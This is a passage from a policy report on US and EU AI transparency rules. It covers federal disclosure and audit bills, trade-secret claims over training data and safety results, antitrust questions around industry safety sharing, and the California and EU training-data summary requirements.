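The FRONTIER Act already addresses much of this problem. A large developer can require the annual auditor to work on its premises and forbid it to copy documents or take notes. The largest developers may also impose security and confidentiality rules on their licensed auditors, but these must be "narrowly tailored", and the auditor must disclose any important limit on its access. An auditor who could see only what the developer has already published would add little. Hedger's objection is therefore a good argument for strict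 handling rules but a weaker one against having audits.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, raises the opposite concern, that the draft would penalise a company for failing to hire an auditor or share its records but might not penalise it for ignoring the auditor's advice. The FRONTIER Act only partly solves this. A company must explain in writing how it will respond, and the auditor must tell the Commerce Department if the danger is imminent, in which case the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model. But the bill has no clear penalty for leaving inadequate safeguards in place when the danger is less urgent.

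### What would happen to state laws

The Great American AI Act, whose sponsors wanted a uniform national standard, would have pre-empted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, so states could not have enforced them. Trahan's office said that this would include California's law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, according to Roll Call. The reports required by the draft did not have to cover training data, so Americans would have lost an existing disclosure without a federal replacement.

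DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) records that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework so far but would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its pre-emption of state laws. In Bullock's view, a fair exchange would replace state rules on safety reports, audits and incidents with stronger federal ones and leave other state laws alone.

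The FRONTIER Act is close to that exchange. It would pre-empt state duties on AI developers only where they concern disclosure, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risks. California's training-data law would probably survive because its purpose is not to control such risks. The narrower pre-emption has no end date, whereas the earlier draft's would have expired after three years. The bill also bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new" obligations. A state could argue that its existing safety law is not new. That reading would defeat the sponsors' aim of a single national standard, but the courts would have to decide.

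### The proposals side by side

| Measure | What developers share | Who receives it | How much detail | Who checks | Penalty | What developers may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledge, 2023 | Safety information | The public, and loosely governments and other companies | Company decides | Nobody | None | Results it thinks irresponsible to publish |
| European Parliament's position, 2023 | Use of copyrighted training data | The public | "Sufficiently detailed summary" | Regulators | Up to €10 million or 2% of turnover | No specific exception |
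| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Training activity, weight security, red-team results | Commerce Department | Department decides | Commerce Department | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison | No trade-secret exception, but filings are confidential |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, 2023 | Training data, limitations, testing | The public and the FTC | FTC decides | FTC | FTC penalties | FTC decides |
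| Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act, 2024 | Copyrighted works in training data | Copyright Office, then the public | "Sufficiently detailed summary" | Copyright Office | At least $5,000 | No specific exception |
| TRAIN Act, 2024 and 2025 | A rightsholder's works in training data | That rightsholder, in confidence | Enough to identify the works | Courts | Court presumes copying | No trade-secret exception |
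| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, 2026 | Training data, limitations, testing | The public and the FTC | Broad summary, with details for the FTC to settle | FTC | FTC penalties | Material that affects security or public safety |
| Great American AI Act draft, 2026 | Safety frameworks, model reports, incidents | The public and a federal AI centre | Commerce Department may set minimum quality | Licensed auditors | Up to $1 million a day | May limit auditors' access to protect trade secrets |
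| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Safety frameworks, model reports, incidents | The public and the Commerce Department | Commerce Department sets minimum requirements for frameworks | Outside auditors, licensed for the largest companies | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Trade secrets and security details, from the public |

No American proposal combines a strong duty on training data with a strong duty on safety information. The FRONTIER Act has the most thorough checks but omits training data, while the 2026 transparency bill covers both subjects but requires no outside audit. Congress could pass both bills, since neither would replace the other.

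### Prospects after the November 2026 elections

None of the 2026 proposals had become law by the time Americans voted in November. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July as its latest step. By mid-September, eleven other AI measures had advanced further in committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Later that month, Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

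The elections improved the chances of a law. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda in January 2027, with closer scrutiny of how companies test and monitor their models (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

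They will also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Londono (2026), writing for the free-market Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues that this favours light regulation. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsors make it a plausible starting point, but a new majority may be less willing to accept its limits on state law.

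The Trump administration has meanwhile preferred voluntary agreements. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed one with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to have internal controls, oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the findings. The agreement goes further than the 2023 pledge, which was also voluntary, by including auditors.

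### Is a voluntary pledge good enough?

Speed is the best argument for a pledge. Companies can start following a pledge the day they sign it, while Congress has considered bills on foundation-model transparency since 2023 without passing one. If enacted, the 2026 transparency bill would give the FTC a year to write rules and developers another 90 days to comply, and the FRONTIER Act would give large developers at least a year to publish their frameworks. But companies that sign a pledge quickly may still be slow to disclose. By the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues had still not credited most of the pledge's signatories with reporting safety evaluations.

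Executive Order 14110 was nearly as quick to put in place as the pledge, and it made reporting mandatory. But it lasted less than 15 months, because a president can revoke a predecessor's order. An act of Congress takes longer to pass but is much harder to undo.

Flexibility is a more mixed argument. Companies can change their reports as technology changes, while a law may preserve a bad definition for years. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the Under Secretary can raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but cannot lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models could escape the law, and only Congress could bring them back in. Legislation can avoid this flaw, as the 2026 transparency bill does by letting the FTC update its threshold in either direction.

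A good reason to start with a pledge is that legislators could learn what works before they make disclosure compulsory. The FRONTIER Act does require reports much like those the companies promised in 2023. But Congress seems to have learned more from the states. Bullock found that some of the transparency provisions in the Great American AI Act came almost word for word from California's safety law. The pledge was a poor test of what works because companies reported different things in different ways, and often reported nothing.

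Getting comparable reports from companies is a strong reason to have a law, if the law sets a minimum standard. A legal duty to disclose does not guarantee useful disclosure. Bullock points out that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with California's safety law by publishing a "barebones framework" that describes its practices only in general terms. Its competitors typically publish much more. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks and common formats for reports, which could make companies easier to compare. How well this worked would depend on the department, and Bullock notes that its current secretary, Howard Lutnick, has been sceptical of concerns about AI safety.

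Penalties have the same weakness, because someone has to enforce them. A fine of up to $1 million for each day of a violation could reach $365 million in a year, enough to matter even to a very large developer. If the federal government did not sue, participating state attorneys general could. This partly protects the law from an administration unwilling to enforce it, although a federal case over the same violations would put the states' cases on hold.

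Voluntary promises can also have legal consequences. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October 2026 it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to make sure that any commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators. This is good advice for companies but a problem for a system based on pledges, because regulators can use an exact promise against the company that made it, so a vague promise, or none, is safer.

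Competition creates a similar problem, because a developer that discloses information exposes itself to rivals and copyright owners, while one that stays silent does not. Demand from business customers may keep a few companies, such as IBM, open, but it has not stopped others from disclosing less. A law would make every covered company face roughly the same exposure, so a developer could publish its results without wondering whether its rivals would publish theirs.

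## When training data and safety results count as trade secrets, and what rivals could learn

The FRONTIER Act leaves the meaning of "trade secret" to existing law. No office examines trade secrets the way patent offices examine inventions before granting a patent. A developer decides for itself what to treat as secret, and a court checks the claim only if someone brings a case, so some of what developers call trade secrets might not qualify.

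### What counts as a trade secret

US federal law defines a trade secret in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue under that definition. Almost any business, financial or technical information can qualify, including methods and compilations, if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret, and it must have "independent economic value, actual or potential" because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and could not readily find it out by proper means. Most states use a very similar definition from the *Uniform Trade Secrets Act* (1985), a model law by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws.

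The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), usually called the Trade Secrets Directive, defines a trade secret as information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret.

Under all three laws, information cannot be a trade secret if people in the trade already know it, even if the public does not. The commentary on the Uniform Act gives the example of a metal-casting method that is well known to foundries but unknown to the public. Similarly, few people outside AI know that developers remove duplicate web pages before training, but no developer could claim the idea as a trade secret, because every competitor already knows it.

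The owner doesn't have to take extreme precautions. According to the same commentary, courts have accepted warning employees that a secret exists, limiting access to those who need it and controlling entry to a plant. The owner can share the secret with staff and licensees under such controls, but may lose it by describing it in an advertisement or a trade journal. A developer could therefore show its data recipe to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement without losing the trade secret.

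### Why independent discovery and reverse engineering are lawful

Trade-secret law forbids dishonest ways of getting information, such as theft, bribery and breach of a duty of secrecy. It doesn't give anyone an exclusive right to the information itself. A competitor who discovers the same method independently may use it, and may hold its own trade secret in it. A competitor may also buy a product and work backwards to find out how its maker produced it, which is called reverse engineering.

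The owner of a trade secret has to accept the risk that someone else will work it out, because the owner gives the public nothing in return for protection. An inventor gets a patent, a temporary monopoly, in exchange for publishing the invention. If secrecy conferred the same monopoly, inventors would have little reason to publish, and the monopoly could last for ever.

Even someone who stole a trade secret may eventually be allowed to use it. Under the Uniform Act, a court order against using a stolen secret should generally last only as long as it takes to remove the thief's head start over honest competitors. AI developers replace their leading models every few months, so such an order might not last long.

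Reverse engineering an AI model is difficult because nobody can read the training recipe from the weights. But a competitor can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Developers usually forbid this in their terms of service. Breaking those terms may be a breach of contract, but it is less clearly theft of a trade secret. Under American law, breaching a duty to maintain secrecy is improper, but a promise not to train on a model's answers is not obviously a promise to keep them secret. In the EU, a contract can forbid reverse engineering, although the law may limit such terms.

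### Other protections that developers call confidentiality

Companies often describe information as "proprietary" or "confidential" without explaining which protection they mean. The table compares six.

| Protection | What it covers | May a rival use the same thing after working it out alone? | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | Valuable information that its owner keeps secret | Yes | When the industry generally knows it |
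| Patent | An invention that its owner has described publicly | No | Usually 20 years after filing |
| Copyright | The wording of a text or program, but not its facts or ideas | Yes | Decades after the author's death |
| Contractual duty of confidence | Whatever the parties agree to keep private | Yes | When the agreement ends |
| Confidential business information held by an agency | Commercial information that a company gave the government | Yes | When the agency's rules allow release |
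| Information withheld for security | Details that would help someone cause harm | Yes | When the danger has passed |

Several reasons for restricting information can apply to one document. Suppose a developer hires outside experts to test whether its model can help someone make a pathogen. Copyright covers the wording of the experts' report, and a contract stops them from discussing it. Their method of scoring the model's answers might be a trade secret. The most harmful answers should stay private because they are dangerous, even if no competitor would pay for them.

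The reason for keeping information secret affects who may see it and how long it stays secret. A competitor's possible gain is no reason to hide a document from a regulator that doesn't build models and must keep it confidential. A security risk may justify hiding how someone got round a safeguard until the developer has fixed the safeguard, but not necessarily afterwards.

Copyright causes particular confusion because developers often don't own the copyright in their training data. A company that trained on a published novel cannot claim the novel as its trade secret. At most, it can keep secret that it chose that novel, or how it selected and processed the whole collection.

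Information that does not qualify as a trade secret may still stay private once the government has it, because the Freedom of Information Act also exempts confidential business information.

### Hard cases

Hattingh (2026) points out in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that companies can more easily claim secrecy for specific instructions than for general descriptions, because competitors can copy the instructions directly. Information that is valuable because it helps a company compete fits the definition of a trade secret well, while information that would only embarrass the company or help someone sue it fits badly.

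The federal definition refers to other people who could "obtain economic value" from the information. An author who won damages after learning that a developer had copied their book would arguably obtain such value. On that reading, however, a company could claim its own wrongdoing as a trade secret, which would be hard to reconcile with the law's aim of maintaining commercial ethics. The introduction to the EU directive is broader than the American definition, because it recognises value where disclosure would harm the holder's "business or financial interests". The directive also protects people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the public interest.

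A list of the public websites a developer crawled might qualify as a trade secret. Under the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states, a novel compilation can be a trade secret even if every part of it is generally known. A list of 5,000 sites that a developer chose after months of experiments could meet that standard. A list that mostly repeats Common Crawl probably could not, because any competitor can download the same archive. Developers also have a legal reason to keep such a list private, because website owners can often see a crawler's visits in their own records but not whether the developer used their pages for training.

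Developers have a stronger case for keeping secret the proportions in which they mix their sources, because the exact figures would save a competitor some trial runs. The figures would still be of limited value to a competitor, since the best mixture depends partly on the data available. Fear of lawsuits explains little of this secrecy, because the figures would not show an author whether a particular book was in the data.

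An unusual filtering method is probably the clearest trade secret. Hattingh gives the example of a developer with a new rule for filtering data that produces some ability more efficiently than publicly known methods. The developer could disclose that it filters its data without disclosing the rule, so it cannot refuse to describe its filtering in general terms just because one step is secret.

The price of a data licence can be a trade secret even though it isn't technical information. A competitor who knew what a developer paid a newspaper for its archive could make a better offer, and other newspapers could demand the same price. Keeping the price secret becomes less valuable as the deal ages and prices change. The price may also matter in a copyright case, because it is evidence that developers could have paid for similar material instead of taking it. A developer may therefore want to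 hide the price from a court as well as from competitors, but only the need to keep it from competitors supports a trade-secret claim.

The result of a failed safety test could be a trade secret, depending on what it reveals. Trade secrets include negative results, and the Uniform Act's commentary mentions expensive research showing that a process will not work. If a developer spent months on a safeguard that failed, a competitor that learned of the failure could save money by not trying it. But if the test showed only that the developer's chatbot gives dangerous advice, keeping the result secret would mainly spare the developer embarrassment, and that result is what a regulator or customer most needs to know. The developer could usually report the failure without explaining how it built the safeguard.

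Information about an incident that harmed users has the weakest claim to trade secret protection. The people harmed already know part of what happened, and the company probably wants to stay silent mainly to protect its reputation and avoid lawsuits. Some details of the cause might still qualify, for example if an unusual training method caused the fault. The developer could remove those details and still publish the date, the harm, the number of people affected and the steps it took in response.

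### The argument for secrecy

The commercial argument against disclosure has four premises:

1. The information is secret.
2. Its secrecy makes it valuable.
3. The disclosure demanded would pass that value to competitors.
4. The lost incentive to invest would do more harm than the disclosure would do good.

The argument works only if all four are true of the same piece of information. xAI has made a constitutional version of the argument in a lawsuit against California's training-data law.

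#### Whether the information is secret

The main reason to doubt that developers' techniques stay secret is that people change jobs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and engineers often move between the leading developers, taking their knowledge with them. California generally does not enforce agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, and EU law does not count the experience and skills that employees gain in the normal course of their work as trade secrets. After enough moves, a technique that one company considers secret may be common knowledge among its competitors.

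Former employees still may not take files or use everything they remember, and few could memorise the exact settings of a large training run. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that companies are turning to trade-secret lawsuits against competitors and former staff, partly because other intellectual-property law protects AI technology poorly. The lawsuits are evidence that companies take these secrets seriously, although a company may also sue to discourage employees from leaving. The premise is therefore plausible for exact recipes but weak for methods that most of the industry uses.

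#### Whether secrecy makes it valuable

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware, computing power, data and training method, citing both competition and safety in its technical report. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time. The safety reason has some merit, because instructions for building a powerful model could help someone build one without safeguards. But it is a much weaker reason for withholding facts such as whether the training data included private messages.

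Developers may also keep training data secret to avoid copyright claims. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A developer that had done something similar would have a strong financial reason not to disclose it, even if its book collection gave it no advantage over competitors.

What a company discloses can help show whether it is worried about competitors or copyright. A developer worried only about competitors might name the books it used, which others can buy, but hide its filters and proportions, while one worried only about copyright might hide the books and disclose the rest. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored low for openness about training data in the 2025 transparency index, which is consistent with either motive.

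A trade-secret claim doesn't fail just because the developer has another reason for secrecy. A filtering method, for example, can be valuable to competitors even if its owner also fears a lawsuit. The developer should still have to explain the competitive value of each item it withholds, because a general reference to competition could be used to justify withholding anything.

#### Whether disclosure would help competitors

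Openly documented models provide some of the best evidence that a description of how a dataset or model was made can help others reproduce it. Ai2 needed only the published instructions for a rewritten mathematics dataset to make a version that performed better than the original. In January 2025, DeepSeek described how it had trained its R1 reasoning model but did not release the training data. Within two weeks, Hugging Face had started a public project, Open-R1, to rebuild the missing data and code.

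These examples involved detailed methods, while most disclosure laws and proposals require much less detail. Hattingh doubts that summaries like OpenAI's and Anthropic's would give away a trade secret. How useful a published method is also depends on the reader's other resources. Anyone can study how Ai2 built Olmo 3, but building a larger model still takes chips, engineers and money.

OpenAI's most important competitors, such as Google and Meta, already have their own data centres, so a training technique might be exactly what they lack. Even a summary of training data could help them if it were precise. For example, a sudden increase in the amount of biological data might reveal what a company planned to sell next. Broad ranges, like those on the EU's form, would reduce this risk.

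Safety information is different because the public often benefits when competitors copy it. If one developer finds a better way to stop its model from helping with a cyberattack, other models become safer when their developers use it too. The original developer may lose a selling point, but that is a weaker reason for secrecy than losing a method that makes its model more capable.

#### Whether the lost incentive outweighs the public benefit

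The EU directive protects trade secrets on the grounds that companies invest in new knowledge partly because they expect to profit from being first, and will invest less if others can take the results. This is a reasonable argument against forcing a developer to publish an expensive filtering method on the day it releases a model.

It is uncertain how much disclosure requirements would affect investment. IBM's openness about its training data has not stopped it from selling AI to businesses, but IBM is not competing to build the most capable general-purpose model. Ai2 is an even weaker comparison because grants help fund it. Neither example shows what would happen to investment if OpenAI or Google had to publish as much.

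The public benefit is also hard to measure. Hattingh argues that knowing a model's data sources can help people judge its biases and its exposure to data poisoning, and that collection dates can show where its answers may be out of date. Some risks may become apparent only after publication, as when scientists discover that an ingredient in a product is toxic. Hattingh accepts that disclosure to regulators might meet some of the public's needs with less harm to the company.

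The argument is therefore strongest for exact technical methods and weakest for general descriptions and serious safety failures. Even for real trade secrets, European law does not treat it as decisive. The Trade Secrets Directive allows other laws to require their disclosure to the authorities or the public for reasons of public interest, and it treats legally required disclosure as lawful.

### How secrecy affects competition

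Secrecy can protect companies that are already ahead. A new developer may have to repeat experiments that the leaders finished years ago, and a publisher selling its archive may not know what other publishers received for theirs. In July 2026, the Open Markets Institute (2026), which campaigns against monopolies, joined a legal brief defending California's training-data law. Its representative Karina Montoya argued that a few companies were becoming gatekeepers while telling the public as little as possible about their data.

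But secrecy also protects small companies from large ones. Suppose a start-up finds a way to train a good model with half the usual data. If it had to publish the method, Google could apply it the same week with far more computing power. According to the EU directive, small and medium-sized businesses rely on trade secrets even more than others do. A disclosure rule might help new companies most if it required general information from every developer and more detail only from the largest. This would also limit compliance costs for small developers.

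Private sharing between competitors raises a different problem under antitrust law, which forbids companies from agreeing to fix prices or divide up customers. Exchanging sensitive information can make such agreements easier. If the leading developers told each other what they paid for newspaper archives, they could keep the prices down. If they exchanged release dates, each would know when it could safely delay an improvement. A list of prompts that get around safeguards carries much less risk, because a competitor could learn little from it about prices or plans.

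### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The most important arrangement for private sharing is a voluntary agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association. All its members signed the agreement in March 2025, after their experts and lawyers had worked on it for a year, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. In May 2026 the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

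The agreement covers only three kinds of information. The first is weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round safeguards. The second is threats, such as the methods of people trying to steal or manipulate a model. The third is "capabilities of concern", which include a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously. The agreement does not cover ordinary business information, such as licence prices and release dates, or most information about training data, although a member could warn the others about poisoned data.

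The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including detecting threats, testing models and improving safeguards. For example, a company that receives a set of jailbreaks may use them to create training examples that fix a known safety gap, but not to make its model better at writing advertisements.

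This limit is easy to apply to jailbreaks but harder to apply to capabilities. If OpenAI told Google that an unreleased model had become much better at finding software flaws, Google would learn about a danger and also about a competitor's progress. Its engineers could not forget about that progress when planning their own model. The full agreement is not public, as a commenter pointed out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders cannot check whether or how the members enforce the limit.

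The Frontier Model Forum reported in February 2026 that its members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Its update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, says the exchange helped companies make their models safer, but does not give the number of reports or identify any flaw that a company fixed. The Forum planned to include other frontier developers next. In its May paper, it was still exploring how to share suitable information with governments, so the agreement has so far done little for officials or academics.

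The same paper warns against making companies report something to a regulator just because they shared it in a forum, since they would then share less. This concern is fair for early warnings and near misses, but a company should still have to report a serious incident that it has already discussed with competitors. A law can avoid both problems by basing the duty to report on what happened, regardless of whether the company told the Forum.

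### Whether developers need an antitrust exemption

Developers have since used the Forum to protect their own models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information to detect distillation by Chinese competitors. They were unsure how much they could share under antitrust guidelines, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat*.

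Some legislators want to remove that uncertainty. In June 2026 Representative Bob Latta submitted an amendment to the House Rules Committee (2026) that would have protected some good-faith sharing, but not exchanges of price or cost information. A company would have had to prove that it qualified for the exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had also tried to put a narrow exemption into the annual defence bill.

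A separate bill followed in July. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let competitors exchange information about certain AI security risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI, if their only purpose was to reduce those risks. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) explains that companies would have to notify the Justice Department before any coordinated action, and that price-fixing and boycotts would remain illegal.

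The bill treats two very different activities together. Sharing a jailbreak helps a company's competitors improve their products, while agreeing to delay new models could leave customers with worse ones. In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The claim concerns subscribers who may have lost out from slower progress, not the exchange of safety results.

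Supporters of an exemption see both activities as responses to the same competitive pressure. According to a commentary in Just Security, antitrust fears are a central reason developers do not work together on security or take enough time to check new models. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not.

Opponents suspect the companies want protection from competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Law360 reports that the Trump administration described the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

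Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but thought official guidance would help. Several recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge a plan. One expert cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers ban competitive bidding in the name of public safety. The Chamber had asked about agreements to slow the release of new capabilities, so exchanges of test results should be easier to justify. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

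Antitrust guidance therefore looks like a better first step than an exemption, at least for sharing information. It could confirm that developers may exchange jailbreaks, threat reports and dangerous test results, while warning them not to discuss prices or release dates. Antitrust law is a poor excuse for keeping safety results from the public or the government, because a developer can publish a test report or send it to a regulator without making any agreement with a competitor.

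## Public summaries of training data in California and the European Union

Two laws now require AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. California's law lists twelve topics to cover and lets developers decide how much detail to give. The European Union's requires them to fill in a set form. Neither law requires developers to list individual works. Trade-secret claims are weakest when developers must give only general descriptions like these, yet the largest developers have mostly disclosed less than the EU form requires.

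### California's twelve topics

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any generative AI system that Californians can use and that came out on or after 1 January 2022. The developer must post documentation about the training data on its website, and must do so again before each new release or substantial modification. According to the text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, the documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers:

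1. their sources or owners
2. how they further the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, which can be a range or an estimate
4. the types of data points
5. whether they include anything under copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. whether the developer cleaned or modified them, and why
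10. when the data was collected, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used them
12. whether the developer used synthetic data, which computers generate.

A developer can answer topics 5 to 8 and topic 12 with a yes or no. A "yes" to topic 5 is of little use to an author, because copyright protects most of the text on the web. The answer to topic 1 could be much more useful, but the law does not specify whether "sources" means named websites or something as broad as "the public internet".

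The law applies to anyone, including government agencies and small companies, who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for the public. It counts fine-tuning and testing as training. It exempts only systems whose sole purpose is security or flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies.

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out that the act does not define "high-level", has no compliance mechanism and does not mention trade secrets. The act gives developers no right to withhold a secret, but because "high-level" is undefined, they can usually avoid revealing one by keeping their descriptions general. xAI nevertheless argues that the law forces it to give up trade secrets, and is appealing against a March 2026 ruling against it.

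AB 2013 also sets no penalty. To enforce it, the state's attorney general would have to rely on another law, most likely California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. That amount would be trivial for a large developer unless a court counted many violations.

### The EU's compulsory form

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, including providers of free and open-source models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The European Commission released the form for these summaries in July 2025, and its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) explains how to fill it in. The summary covers every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning, whether or not anyone owns rights in the data. It does not have to cover documents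 that a finished model looks up while answering a question, unless the model learns from them.

The amount of detail depends on where the data came from:

| Part of the form | What the developer must disclose | What it may keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Overall size | A broad range for each type of data, such as text or images | The exact size and the mix of sources |
| Public datasets | A name and link for each large dataset, and a general description of the rest | How much it took from each |
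| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has such licences, and for which types of data | Who granted them, and the price |
| Other private datasets | Names, if already publicly known, and otherwise a general description | Names that are not public |
| Pages the developer crawled | The crawler's name, purpose and behaviour, the collection dates, the types of site and a list of the main domains | Individual pages and smaller domains |
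| User data | Whether it trained on users' data, and from which services | How much it used |
| Synthetic data | Which models on the market generated it, and a description of any others | The generated data itself |
| Other sources | A description, for example of books it scanned or answers that people wrote for it | Individual items |
| Processing | How it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content | How it selected data to make the model more capable |

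The size ranges are very wide. For text, they are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. For images, they are under 1 million, 1 million to 1 billion, and over 1 billion. For both audio and video, they are under 10,000 hours, 10,000 to 1 million, and over 1 million.

A public dataset counts as "large" if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of that type that the developer used. For example, if all the text in Ai2's Dolma 3 counted as public datasets, the threshold would be nearly 180 billion tokens. Ai2 would have to name its biggest sources but could leave out Wikipedia, which supplied only 2.51 billion tokens, even though many readers would want to know about it.

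The domain list may be the most revealing part of the form. A developer must list the top 10% of the domains it crawled, "determined by the size of the content scraped". Small and medium-sized firms need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of this rule. A developer that crawled ten million domains would have to list a million of them if the 10% refers to the number of domains, but perhaps only a few hundred very large sites if it refers to the amount of content. A small firm with the same crawl would list no more than 1,000.

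The list covers only pages that the developer collected or had someone collect for it. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a developer that uses it must name and link to the archive but does not have to list any domains from it. Two developers could therefore train on the same pages and have to disclose different things about them.

The Commission decided against requiring a list of individual works, because the law calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" but not technically detailed. It recommends that developers answer when a rightsholder asks whether they trained on material from a domain missing from the published list of domains. An answer would help the owner of a small website more than the list would, but developers are free to refuse.

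### Dates, fines and enforcement

Since 2 August 2025, developers have had to publish a summary of a new model's training data by the time the model goes on the EU market. For models that were already on the market, they have until 2 August 2027. They may leave gaps in the summaries for these older models if the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, but they must identify and justify each gap. A developer that keeps training a model on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

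The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form properly and order corrections, but it will not check whether particular works were in the training data. It can also act on complaints and on warnings from a panel of independent experts, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

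Developers mostly ignored the form during the first year. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, and Google released Gemini 3 that November, each with only a very brief description of its training data. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, by Open Future, a European group that campaigns for open access to knowledge, found that neither description came close to the detail the form requires. According to the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not published a proper summary in March 2026, although several smaller developers had.

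Many more summaries appeared as the enforcement date approached. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39 by 7 August (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The possibility of a fine seems to have prompted more summaries in a few months than the duty to publish alone had in a year.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules, including companies that had not published the form or had not answered earlier informal questions (Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). A company that does not reply can receive a second request, and a fine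 if it ignores that too. Mätzler adds that the Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, so an author who finds a summary incomplete can report it.

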